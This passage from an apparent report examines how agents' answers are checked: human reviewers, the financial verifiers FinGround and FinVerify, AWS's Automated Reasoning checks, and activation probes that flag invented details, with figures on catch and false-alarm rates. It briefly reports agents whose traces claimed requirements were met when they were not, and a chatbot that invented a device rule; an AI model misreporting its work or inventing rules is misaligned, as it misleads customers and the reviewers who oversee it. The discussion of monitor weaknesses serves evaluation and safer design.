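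This argument applies more strongly to the person who set the task than to an employee reviewing replies to customers. Like the agent, the employee doesn't know which days a family plans to visit, so the agent would do better to ask the family before calculating. The policy and the order record determine the right answer to most refund questions, and the customer's preferences matter less.

A simpler reason to keep reviewers is that they caught about half of the wrong answers in the final study. Without a reviewer or some other check, all of those answers would have gone out.

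### Changes that might help reviewers

The most direct improvement would be to show any input the agent guessed. For the aquarium, the screen could say "Youth price not found; estimated at $20" beside the final saving. Participants in the Microsoft studies liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors. They also wanted to know when the agent couldn't find something it had looked for.

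In the final study, a requirement got a tick whenever the trace listed it as met, even if it wasn't. The researchers suspect these ticks contributed to misplaced confidence. A tick should therefore depend on evidence from outside the agent's account, such as the ticket page or the order record. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly suggest making clear what a passed test shows and highlighting requirements that no test covers.

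Another option is to show the case against an answer as well as the case for it. When Palod and colleagues did this, people accepted 47% of the wrong answers instead of 54%, and 68% of the right ones instead of 60%. The improvement on wrong answers was about seven judgments out of nearly 100, so it needs confirming in a larger test.

A company could also hide the agent's figure until the reviewer has looked it up. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's answers helped people when the model was right but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. For example, a reviewer could find the youth price independently, and the system could then compare it with the agent's number. This would take longer than approving a finished answer, but the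 reviewer couldn't just accept the agent's guess.

The Microsoft researchers prepared the summaries and highlights by hand. A company would need software to find the agent's assumptions, and if that software missed the guessed price, the reviewer would see a list of assumptions with no sign of the problem.

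## FinGround and FinVerify: automatic checks on financial figures

In the last of the Microsoft studies, people spent nearly four minutes on each of an agent's answers and still missed about half of the wrong ones. A program can check an answer in a few seconds. Company figures suit automatic checking because they can usually be compared with an official record.

FinGround and FinVerify are research systems that check financial figures, mainly against the reports that US companies file with the SEC. FinGround rewrites the claims that fail its checks. FinVerify accepts or rejects an answer, or abstains if it can't find enough evidence.

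### How FinGround checks an answer

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the example of an answer that puts a company's gross margin at 62.4% when it is 58.1%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of the goods sold. The company's filing may not state this figure, so the checker may have to calculate it.

FinGround first retrieves evidence. A small model sorts the question by difficulty. For a simple question, FinGround runs a keyword search for one passage. For a harder one, it also searches by meaning and looks through tables, comparing the question with both the cells and their column headings. For the hardest questions, it runs several rounds of searching and reasoning. FinGround keeps every table cell with its row and column labels, because a number like "4.2" can't be used as evidence without them.

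FinGround then splits the answer into single claims. For example, "Revenue grew 15% to $42.3 billion, with a gross margin of 62.4%" contains three claims, and a checker that checked the whole sentence at once might miss a wrong margin because the revenue was right. FinGround sorts the claims into six types and checks each type differently.

| Type of claim | Example of an error | Check |
|---|---|---|
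| Numerical | Revenue of $42.3 billion instead of $38.7 billion | Match the figure with a table cell |
| Temporal | A fall in revenue placed in the wrong quarter | Extract and compare the dates |
| Entity and attribute | The chief operating officer named as finance chief | Match the name with the role |
| Comparative | Growth of 15% instead of 8% | Redo the arithmetic |
| Regulatory | An invented reference to an SEC rule | Look it up in a database of regulations |
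| Computational | A gross margin of 62.4% instead of 58.1% | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |

A separate model pairs each claim with a passage or table cell. It gets roughly 13% of these pairings wrong, which can make a correct claim fail or an incorrect one pass.

To check a computational claim, FinGround chooses one of 47 formula templates, recalculates the result from table cells, and allows a 0.5% difference for rounding. If revenue were $1,000 million and the cost of goods sold were $419 million, the gross margin would be (1,000 − 419) / 1,000 = 58.1%, so a claimed margin of 62.4% would fail.

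FinGround labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. It doesn't pass a claim just because nothing contradicts it, so it resembles the stricter monitor that should have stopped Cursor's invented device rule.

Finally, FinGround searches again for evidence on the failed claims, rewrites them and cites the page or table cell. In a test on 300 rewritten claims, 93.2% were faithful to the source, but 4.1% contained a new error. The risk grows with the number of repairs, and 14.3% of answers with three or more repairs contained a new error. A company can instead have FinGround remove failed claims, which seems safer when a wrong correction would be as harmful as the original mistake.

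### Accuracy, delay and cost

Running a large model on every claim is slow and expensive, so Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3,200 examples and trained a much smaller model to imitate it. They tested both on 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims. Precision here is the share of flagged claims that were false.

| Model | Precision | Catch rate | p95 latency per query | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
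| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 95.9% | 8.2 seconds | $0.047 |
| Smaller model | 92.7% | 90.2% | 3.8 seconds | $0.003 |

The smaller model is much cheaper but misses more than twice as many false claims, 9.8% instead of 4.1%.

It is not quite clear who decided which claims were false. The researchers write that three financial experts labelled the test set, but elsewhere describe the main result as agreement with GPT-4o's labels. This probably matters little, because the smaller model scored almost as well on 200 examples that experts labelled independently.

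The catch rate fell to 71.4% in a test on 50 claims whose false figure was within 5% of the true one. Stricter matching caught 89% of these errors but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that people must check every numerical claim if a small error would matter. Small errors usually matter in fees and refunds, because the customer expects the exact amount.

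Checking one claim takes at most 340 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The 3.8 seconds for a whole query is the sum of the 95th-percentile delays for retrieval, checking and rewriting. This is probably an overestimate for those three steps, since they are seldom all slow at once, but it doesn't appear to include the time needed to write the original answer. An analyst can easily wait this long, but a customer in a chat window would notice the delay.

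Checking the 10,000 answers in the earlier worked example would cost $30, at $0.003 each. Reviewers needed 500 hours to read them all. The $30 doesn't include the time people spend dealing with flags.

FinGround removed many unsupported claims without making answers much more accurate. This is possible because an answer can contain only true statements from a filing and still not answer the question. On FinQA, a set of questions about earnings reports, 18.6% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers were contradicted or unverifiable, compared with 3.6% for FinGround. FinGround answered 75.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o alone and 75.8% for GPT-4o with FinGround's search results.

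*CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) criticises FinGround for checking claims only after a model has drafted the answer. The paper's system collects and tests evidence for each claim before it writes the final response. It declined to answer 5.4% of 500 questions about the annual reports of Bangladesh's central bank.

### The four-week pilot

Guo and colleagues also tried FinGround with 24 analysts at one financial firm. Over four weeks, the analysts asked it 1,847 questions about 43 company filings. They reported 27 false claims that FinGround had missed, and 56% of these involved calculated figures.

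The researchers give the miss rate as 3.8%, but 27 is only 1.5% of 1,847. A rate of 3.8% would require a total of about 710, and they don't state what they divided by. They may have counted only the queries in which FinGround rewrote something. Their timing figures put these at about 38% of queries, which would be about 702 in the pilot, and 27 is 3.8% of 702.

The 27 misses are only the ones analysts noticed, so neither percentage is a true miss rate. If analysts noticed half of the misses, as participants in the Microsoft study noticed half of the wrong answers, FinGround missed about 54.

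The analysts overrode FinGround at a steady rate of about 6% throughout the pilot. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not tire of its alerts. But the rate could also have been steady because analysts checked only the obvious cases from the start. Guo and colleagues also worry about automation bias and recommend periodic spot checks.

Twenty of the 24 analysts rated FinGround at least 4 out of 5 for practical acceptability. They particularly liked messages that put the two figures side by side, such as $4.2 billion in the source and $4.8 billion in the answer. They also preferred a link to the exact table cell over a link to a paragraph, because they could check a cell in seconds. These preferences could help in designing a reviewer's screen, but the pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether FinGround reduced analysts' mistakes.

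### Flags when few claims are false

Roughly a fifth of the claims in FinGround's main test were false, judging from the rates given for each type. The share may be far lower in real financial text. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) checked 77,272 claims in 1,440 memos written by language models and found that official disclosures refuted between 1.17% and 1.77% of them. Even so, 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim, because they averaged more than 50 claims each.

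Suppose that 2% of 1,000 claims are false, and that a monitor catches 90% of the false claims and has a false positive rate of 6.1%, the rate Guo and colleagues report.

| | False claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Passed | 2 | 920 | 922 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 78 flags, or 23%, are right. The monitor is no worse than before, but correct claims now outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so most flags are on correct claims even though the monitor wrongly flags only a small share of them.

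The 6.1% may be too high for this calculation. FinGround's precision and catch rate in the main test imply that it flagged only about 2% of the correct claims. At that rate, the monitor would raise about 20 false alarms and roughly half of its flags would be right. In the pilot, the 6.1% may refer to something else, such as the share of FinGround's verdicts that analysts overrode. A company would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own answers before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

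Checkers for invented academic references, the kind of error in Deloitte's report, have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) estimates that if 2% of references are false, the best checkers find one real error for every six to ten flags.

The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of claims in an answer. The answers in FinGround's test contained about four claims each. If each correct claim has a 6.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, an entirely correct four-claim answer has a 22% chance of at least one. For an entirely correct memo with 50 claims, the chance is about 96%.

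The monitor can still save reviewers a lot of work. In the earlier example, they took 50 hours to read 1,000 randomly chosen answers and caught 14 fabrications. At the same speed and catch rate, they could read the 78 flagged claims in about four hours and catch 12 or 13. This assumes they don't start dismissing flags because most are wrong.

### Correct numbers with the wrong meaning

Finding a number in a filing doesn't show that an agent has used it correctly. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which appears in a filing but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

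Zhu and colleagues checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right company or group, quantity, period and unit.

| Agent's model | Number matched its source | Number matched but had the wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% |

The problem persists even in these newer, better models. It was worst for questions about a group's combined holdings, where fewer than half of the claims had the right meaning, although those results come from only nine groups.

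A customer service agent could make the same mistake by quoting a $25 transfer fee that applies to a different type of account. A monitor that only searched the fee schedule for "$25" would approve the reply. FinGround extracts the company, period and unit as well as the value, so it should catch some of these errors.

The checker can also misjudge meaning. Zhu and colleagues' automatic scorer initially marked only 70.8% of Claude's claims as having the right meaning. After they fixed 18 kinds of fault in the scorer, the figure rose to 93.8% for the same answers, so most of the errors first reported were scoring errors. A financial analyst's review suggested that the corrected scorer was still wrong about roughly 20% of the claims it failed and 5% of those it passed.

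### Five kinds of error in agents' answers

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is meant to check what a figure means as well as where it came from. The researchers began with 357 answers to financial questions from agents using five different models. The dataset's makers had marked 190 of these answers as wrong, and the researchers sorted those into five categories by the earliest cause of the error. The paper gives five examples, apparently in the same order as the categories, so the pairing of examples with categories here is an inference.

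| Category | What goes wrong | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | The period is wrong, outdated or not yet available | 3 | The agent compares Walmart's 2025 figure with Tesla's 2024 figure |
| Source fidelity | The evidence is missing, wrong or doesn't support the claim | 145 | The agent reads the wrong table and reports an 8.9% fall in Walmart's foreign income, which rose 65.6% |
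| Comparability | The figures don't belong together | 8 | The agent divides the revenue of a Caterpillar division by the wrong total |
| Accounting integrity | The arithmetic or sign is wrong | 2 | The agent calculates −6 and reports an increase of $6 million |
| Financial-model fidelity | The definition, formula or interpretation is wrong | 32 | The agent calls 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations a majority |

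Only two of the 190 errors were in the accounting category, so a checker that only reran the agents' calculations would have found very few of them. However, a language model assigned every category in a single pass, and no person checked its work. The large share of source-fidelity errors is plausible, but the exact counts are uncertain.

In the Caterpillar question, the agent had to work out how significant the company's Resource Industries division was. It divided the division's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. It should have divided by the combined revenue of the company's reportable segments, the divisions for which Caterpillar publishes separate results, and got 17.5%. The agent had found both totals, and its arithmetic was correct. A reviewer who looked up the two figures it used and repeated the calculation would have approved the answer.

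### How FinVerify reaches a verdict

In FinVerify, a language model first picks out the figures that an answer depends on. For each figure, it must supply an exact quotation from the evidence, along with the period, unit and company. An ordinary program then checks that the quotation appears in the evidence and contains the figure. FinVerify discards any quotation that fails, so the model can't support a figure with an invented quotation, though it can still attach the wrong year to a real quotation.

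Fixed rules then determine which of the five categories apply, and FinVerify runs the checks for each.

- **Accept:** every check that applies has passed.
- **Reject:** at least one check has proved an error.
- **Abstain:** no check has proved an error, but at least one lacked the evidence to finish.

Passing one check can't make up for failing another. An answer with correct arithmetic still fails if it relies on a document published after the date in the question.

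For some calculations, FinVerify uses a solver called Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. FinVerify gives it three kinds of condition:

xᵢ = bᵢ for every input

v̂ = f(x₁, x₂, …)

|v̂ − v| ≤ τ

Each input x must equal the value b found in the evidence. The expected result v̂ must follow from those inputs by the formula f. The agent's figure v may differ from v̂ by no more than a small rounding allowance τ. The answer passes if all three conditions can hold at once.

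One answer gave Texas Instruments' total current assets (cash and other assets it expects to turn into cash within about a year) as $8,946 million. FinVerify's language model found four items in the filing that added up to this amount (3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102). The figures were real and the sum was correct, but it left out inventory of $4,804 million. Companies also file machine-readable rules stating which items make up each total, and the rule for Texas Instruments listed inventory as a fifth item, making the true total $13,750 million. The difference was too large to be explained by rounding, so FinVerify rejected the answer.

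A simple calculator would have found the same discrepancy, but the solver can also list the conditions that conflict, so a reviewer knows where to look. In its main test on filed company data, FinVerify recalculated figures directly instead of using Z3.

Both methods depend on having the right formula, and FinVerify must not take it from the answer it is checking. It looks first in the wording of the question, then in the company's filed rules, then in a list of standard definitions. The filed rules specify what belongs in current assets, but they are less likely to specify which total best shows a Caterpillar division's significance, so someone would have to add that definition to the list. If the list contained the wrong total, the solver would prove that 17.5% was an error.

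### Results on agent answers and company filings

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language-model judge, which reads the evidence and an answer and decides whether to accept the answer. They used the 357 agent answers and four sets of shorter questions, including XBRLFiling, whose answers are totals from companies' financial statements. Precision here is the share of accepted answers that were correct.

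| Answers checked | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Precision: FinVerify | Precision: judge | Precision: accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers | 135 of 190 | 21 | 65 of 167 | 76.7% | 56.4% | 46.8% |
| XBRLFiling | 94 of 99 | 1 | 17 of 501 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 83.9% |
| FinanceBench | 11 of 22 | 4 | 6 of 45 | 87.9% | 69.7% | 67.2% |
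| FinQA | 25 of 117 | 49 | 46 of 483 | 89.0% | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| TAT-QA | 4 of 59 | 43 | 13 of 541 | 92.1% | 93.1% | 90.9% |

High precision can be misleading. On TAT-QA, FinVerify's precision was 92.1%, but accepting every answer would have given 90.9%, and FinVerify rejected only four of the 59 wrong answers.

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling because 591 of the 600 questions had a filed rule for calculating the total, and the filings also contained the inputs. Agents' answers contain several claims and often some interpretation, so part of an answer may have no official figure or formula. FinVerify accepted 97% of the right answers on XBRLFiling but only 41% of the agents' right answers.

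The share of wrong answers also explains much of the gap in precision between 76.7% and 99.8%. More than half of the agents' answers were wrong, compared with about 17% on XBRLFiling. If only 17% of the agents' answers had been wrong, and FinVerify had accepted the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before, its precision would have been about 95%, but it would still have accepted only 41% of the right answers.

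The comparison with the judge is skewed in FinVerify's favour. When checking the agents' answers, FinVerify had access to tables from company filings that the judge didn't. On XBRLFiling, the judge received an excerpt with some of the figures removed, which may be why it rejected 247 right answers. The judge was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a simple prompt. A stronger judge with the same documents might come much closer to FinVerify's results.

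Guan and colleagues also developed their five categories from the same 190 wrong answers they used to test FinVerify, so it may do worse on new ones. They did not test how much each category of check contributes.

FinVerify builds on an earlier system, *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), which introduced the method of checking answers against filed figures and formulas. On the same XBRLFiling answers, VeriFin accepted no wrong answers but rejected 46 right ones, while FinVerify accepted one wrong answer and rejected 17 right ones. On FinanceBench, VeriFin again accepted no wrong answers, while FinVerify accepted four. FinVerify's additional checks therefore haven't clearly made it safer.

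VeriFin accepted only 28 of these FinanceBench answers. All 28 were correct, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12% among accepted answers. Some of its wrong rejections came from confusing dates. For example, it checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026.

Independent tests would help with all of these systems. FinGround, FinVerify and VeriFin each report evaluations by their own developers, and FinVerify, NumTrace and the study of investment memos share an author, Xiao-Yang Liu.

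### Who handles rejections and abstentions

Guan and colleagues intend FinVerify to advise a human reviewer, not to approve answers by itself. FinVerify abstained on 67 of the agents' 357 answers and rejected another 200. A reviewer who checked all of these would see three quarters of the answers, and 21 of the 90 that FinVerify accepted would still be wrong. On XBRLFiling, the reviewer would see only 19% of the answers.

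An abstention is little help in judging whether an answer is right. Of the 67 answers on which FinVerify abstained, 34 were wrong and 33 were right, close to the proportions in the whole set. The reviewer has to find evidence that the program couldn't find or interpret, so these answers may take longer than average to review. FinVerify records which check it couldn't finish, so if a publication date is missing, the reviewer can look that up first.

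Rejected answers also need review, because 65 of the 200 were right. A company without enough reviewers could block everything that FinVerify didn't accept, but this would withhold 98 of the agents' 167 right answers as well as stopping 169 of their 190 wrong ones.

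## Checking answers against written policy and during generation

FinGround and FinVerify can compare a revenue figure with an official filing, but airlines and shops usually write their fare and refund rules in prose, so a monitor has to interpret the policy as well as the answer. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that turns a policy into logical rules and tests whether an answer follows from them. Another kind of detector examines a language model's internal state as the model generates text, without using the policy, and adds almost no delay.

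### From a policy document to logical rules

Automated Reasoning checks are part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers to companies using language models. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at AWS, describe how the service works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

A company uploads a policy document, and the service splits it into passages. A language model picks out the statements it can express in logic and writes them as variables and rules. A variable can be true or false, a number, or one value from a fixed list. Most rules have the form "if A, then B". The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules from all the passages. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

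Each variable also has a plain-English description, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the most important factor in translating answers accurately. For example, if a description reads only "How long the employee has worked", the service may not convert "2 years" to 24 months.

People can then optionally vet the rules by reading them in structured English, looking at warnings about contradictions, and running test questions whose correct verdicts they know.

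### How an answer gets its verdict

After the agent writes a reply, several language models separately translate the question and the reply into the policy's variables. Each translation contains premises, such as the customer's circumstances, and claims about what follows from them. An and colleagues used three translations and by default required all three to agree. A solver, like the kind FinVerify uses for some calculations, then tests the claims against the rules.

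| Verdict | Meaning | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises prove the claim | Send the reply and keep the proof |
| Invalid | The rules and premises disprove the claim | Rewrite or block the reply |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Add the missing condition, ask the customer, or send the reply with a caveat |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | Check the customer's message, then the policy |
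| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | Ask the customer to clarify, or improve the descriptions |
| Too complex | The text or the rules exceed the service's limits | Shorten the text or split the policy |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | Add variables, or filter out the topic |

The service reports these verdicts but doesn't block anything, so the company's own software has to do that. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* warns that if a developer forgets to mark the text for checking in certain types of request, the request succeeds without being checked and returns no error.

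A reply with several claims can get several verdicts, and AWS suggests acting on the worst. However, its sample code ranks "no translations" as better than "valid", so it would rate a reply as valid if it contained one proven claim and one invented rule that matched no variable. Cursor's one-device rule could have passed the check this way. AWS does advise companies to look at the untranslated parts separately.

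### A bereavement fare in logic

AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates an early version of the service on an imaginary airline that accepts name corrections only by email. The service marked as invalid a reply that a passenger could change a name "at any time, even in person at the airport."

The false answer about Air Canada's bereavement fare would work in much the same way. Suppose that an airline's policy has three variables:

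- b: the customer asked for the fare before travelling;
- f: the person who died was a close relative;
- e: the customer is eligible for the reduced fare.

The policy becomes two rules:

1. if not b, then not e;
2. if b and f, then e.

The agent tells a customer, "You can apply for the bereavement fare after you have travelled." The models translate this into the premise "not b" and the claim "e". The solver uses rule 1 and the premise to derive "not e", which contradicts the claim. The service returns the verdict "invalid" and gives rule 1 as the reason, which the agent can use to rewrite the reply.

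Suppose the agent instead writes, "You can have the reduced fare if you ask before you travel." The premise is now b and the claim is still e, but rule 2 also requires f, so the verdict is only satisfiable. The reply becomes valid if the agent adds that the person who died must have been a close relative. A human reviewer might well have approved the reply without that condition.

A solver is most useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues describe a senior with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. The ticket costs $35.75 with the 40% senior discount, so two Claude models agreed with a chatbot that the senior could not afford the visit. But the park also sells $1 credits for $0.60 each. Using them lowers the discount to 25%, but with 15 credits the visit costs $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable".

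### Wrong rules and wrong translations

The solver's proof is only as reliable as the rules and the translation. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a similar system for checking agents' actions, likewise limits its guarantees to the formal specification and trusted inputs.

The language model might reverse the fare rule by translating "customers must ask before travelling" as "if b, then e". Anyone who asks in time would then get the fare, and nothing would rule out a later request. The false reply would be satisfiable instead of invalid, and a company might send it with a caveat.

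Another mistake could get the false reply approved. The same document may give customers 90 days to return unused tickets, and the model may record this as "if the customer applies within 90 days, then e". The check would then return the agent's claim that a customer can apply within 90 days, even after travelling, as valid, with a proof.

If rule 1 had remained, the two rules would have conflicted and the verdict would have been "impossible". An and colleagues found a conflict like this in Ryanair's refund policy. A general statement denied refunds to passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, but a later passage allowed refunds for some of them, including those denied boarding. The service flagged a correct reply about denied boarding and listed the two conflicting rules, so the reviewers could see what to fix.

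Automatic checks would probably miss the reversed rule. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses an ordinary program to look for contradictions and rules with no effect, and a language model to compare the rules with the original text. The reversed rule contradicts nothing, so only the language model could catch it. A simple test would expose both errors if someone thought to enter a late request and mark it as one the airline must refuse.

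The models can also mistranslate the customer's words. Suppose the rules are correct, and a customer who has already flown out writes, "My grandmother died and I fly home on Friday. Can I still get the bereavement fare for this trip?" The agent answers yes. The models set b to true because Friday's flight is still to come. The reply is then valid under rule 2, even though the customer has missed the deadline.

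Requiring three translations to agree helps only when the models make different mistakes, and all three could misread "I fly home on Friday". Describing b as "true only if the customer has not yet taken any flight on this trip" would make the error less likely. Adding the flight dates from the booking record to the text being checked would be safer still, because customers often leave out details that matter.

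### What "99%" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't explain how the company measured that accuracy. AWS was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

An and colleagues report a score of 99.4%, but for a measure they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

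The test used questions from ConditionalQA, whose answers often depend on conditions in a document. Wrong answers were made by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. The final set had 377 correct answers and 186 that were wrong, incomplete or unsupported. The service checked each answer three times, using rules that nobody had vetted.

The service approved only 10 of the 558 wrong answers, a catch rate of 98.2%. It also failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 85%. Soundness doesn't reflect these false alarms, since a monitor that approved nothing would score 100%. The service's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all answers it judged correctly, was 42%.

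| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agreeing | 10 | 169 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 |
| Language-model judges, three agreeing | 30 | 366 |
| One judge with extended thinking | 49 | 622 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 118 | 976 |

A language-model judge that uses no logic therefore performs fairly close to the service with one translation. The paper used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the single judge, and a newer model may do better. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals by almost two thirds, but it also cut correct approvals by nearly half.

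In the earlier worked example, 200 of 10,000 answers contained a fabrication. At the rates in this test, the service would approve about four of those 200 and 1,464 of the correct answers, leaving 8,532 for human review. Reviewers would need about 427 hours instead of 500. If they again caught 70% of the fabrications they read, about 63 would go out, compared with 60 when they read everything.

An and colleagues accept this loss because a wrong approval can do more harm than an unnecessary referral. They also expect the agent to rewrite many of the rejected replies. On vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. On ConditionalQA, up to ten rounds raised it only from 10.5% to 23.6%.

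The service itself decided which of these rewritten answers were valid. When An and colleagues checked the final ConditionalQA answers with two other automatic methods, soundness was about 90% and 94%. Those methods also make mistakes, which may explain some of the disagreements, but a company shouldn't assume that the 99% still holds after rewriting.

Vetting improved the results in the Ryanair study. Before vetting, the service approved 2 of 18 wrong answers and 11 of 44 correct ones. After several person-hours of work on the rules, it approved none of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones. However, with only 18 wrong answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 19%. People had also seen about two thirds of the test questions while improving the rules.

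An and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong answers in the main test may differ from those real agents write. They also say that numerical tables are hard to turn into rules without human help. Fee schedules are often tables, so a company might do better to look up fees with ordinary software.

An and colleagues made wrong approvals rare, but this led to many referrals. *PL-Guard* (2026) instead translates policies into a probabilistic logic language to avoid unnecessary refusals.

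#### A test outside Amazon

No one seems to have independently measured the service's accuracy. *The cure?* (2025) describes a small informal trial by the consultancy tecRacer, which used an imaginary company that insures people against mythical creatures. The policy covered at most 50 zombies. The service labeled the reply that it didn't cover 51 as valid in one run and "translation ambiguous" in another, although the text was virtually the same.

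In a more worrying result, the verdict changed with the wording of the reply. The policy did not allow vampires and zombies in the same coverage area, and the check returned "impossible" for a reply saying that it covered "some" of each together. When tecRacer changed "some" to five vampires and ten zombies, the check returned "satisfiable", although the reply was apparently still wrong. A handful of questions is too few to estimate an error rate, but these results show that a company should test its rules with several wordings of each question.

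### Hold, stream or retract

Automated Reasoning checks need the complete reply, so they don't work with streaming, in which the customer sees the words as the model writes them, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per check. With three rounds of rewriting, a reply could go through four checks, which would take 20 to 60 seconds. The delay also grows with the number of variables in the policy. HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, which carries AWS's customer stories, says that an education company with ten rules reduced its response time from 8–13 seconds to 1.5 seconds, though this is one customer's figure and not an independent measurement.

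A company using another monitor could release each sentence once it passes, or send the whole reply at once and retract it if it fails. Suppose an agent takes two seconds to write each of four sentences, and the monitor can check several at the same time.

| Design | With a 1-second check | With a 10-second check | What the customer may have read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | Everything appears after 9 seconds | Everything appears after 18 seconds | Only an approved reply |
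| Release each sentence | The first appears after 3 seconds, the last after 9 | The first appears after 12 seconds, the last after 18 | Approved sentences without the rest of the reply |
| Send and retract | Words appear at once, and any retraction comes after 9 seconds | Words appear at once, and any retraction comes after 18 seconds | The whole false reply |

Releasing sentences separately shortens the wait for the first words, but the meaning of one sentence often depends on the next. "You can have the reduced fare" is misleading until the agent adds that the customer must ask before travelling. A strict monitor would block the first sentence even though the full reply was correct, and a looser one would show it before checking the condition. If the condition then failed the check, the customer would see the offer without it.

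Retraction gives the fastest replies but the weakest protection. In 18 seconds, a customer can read a short reply, take a screenshot and close the window. Once the customer has read the reply, the company would have to state the correct rule as well as delete the message, and email the correction if the customer had left. Holding the reply seems worth the wait when it gives a refund amount or a deadline. Retraction is easier to defend for opening hours, because a customer is less likely to lose money within seconds of reading the wrong ones.

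### Reading the model's activations

A detector that checks each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it would avoid much of this delay. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built one to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. It uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token.

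The simplest version is a linear probe, which gives each token a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer near the end of the model. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result into a probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. If the model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the probability should rise at the last digits.

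To get training data, Obeso and colleagues asked language models for long, detailed answers about subjects such as famous people, court cases and scientific topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not. The researchers trained the main probes on about 25,000 answers. In a test with planted errors, the labelling method found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

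The researchers focused on two of Meta's Llama models and repeated the main tests on models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral. They compared the probes with methods that measure a model's uncertainty, such as semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The table gives catch rates for Llama 3.3 70B, with every method set to a false alarm rate of 10%.

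| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token (entropy) | 30% | 24% | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 72% | 71% | 95% |

A linear probe leaves the model unchanged. LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model, improve detection but can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty during training that kept its output close to the original.

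Obeso and colleagues call the added computation negligible. For each token, a linear probe on this model does about 8,000 multiplications, while the model does roughly 70 billion. Semantic entropy is much slower because the model has to write several answers.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop answers midway. When any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped writing and replied with something like "I don't know". On a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally tried to answer about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping doubtful answers raised the share of attempted answers that were correct, but reducing false answers meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct ones. They conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for production use.

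*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, because a linear probe may miss more complex patterns. The method still works token by token, and the paper reports better detection.

#### Invented facts and company policy

These probes estimate whether a model is making something up, not whether its answer matches a company's policy. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on facts that Claude could check on the web, not specifically to find answers that contradict a document supplied to the model. Suppose an airline shortened its refund period last week, and the agent repeats the old period from a page that appeared many times in its training data. The probe may give the outdated answer a low score because the model isn't making anything up.

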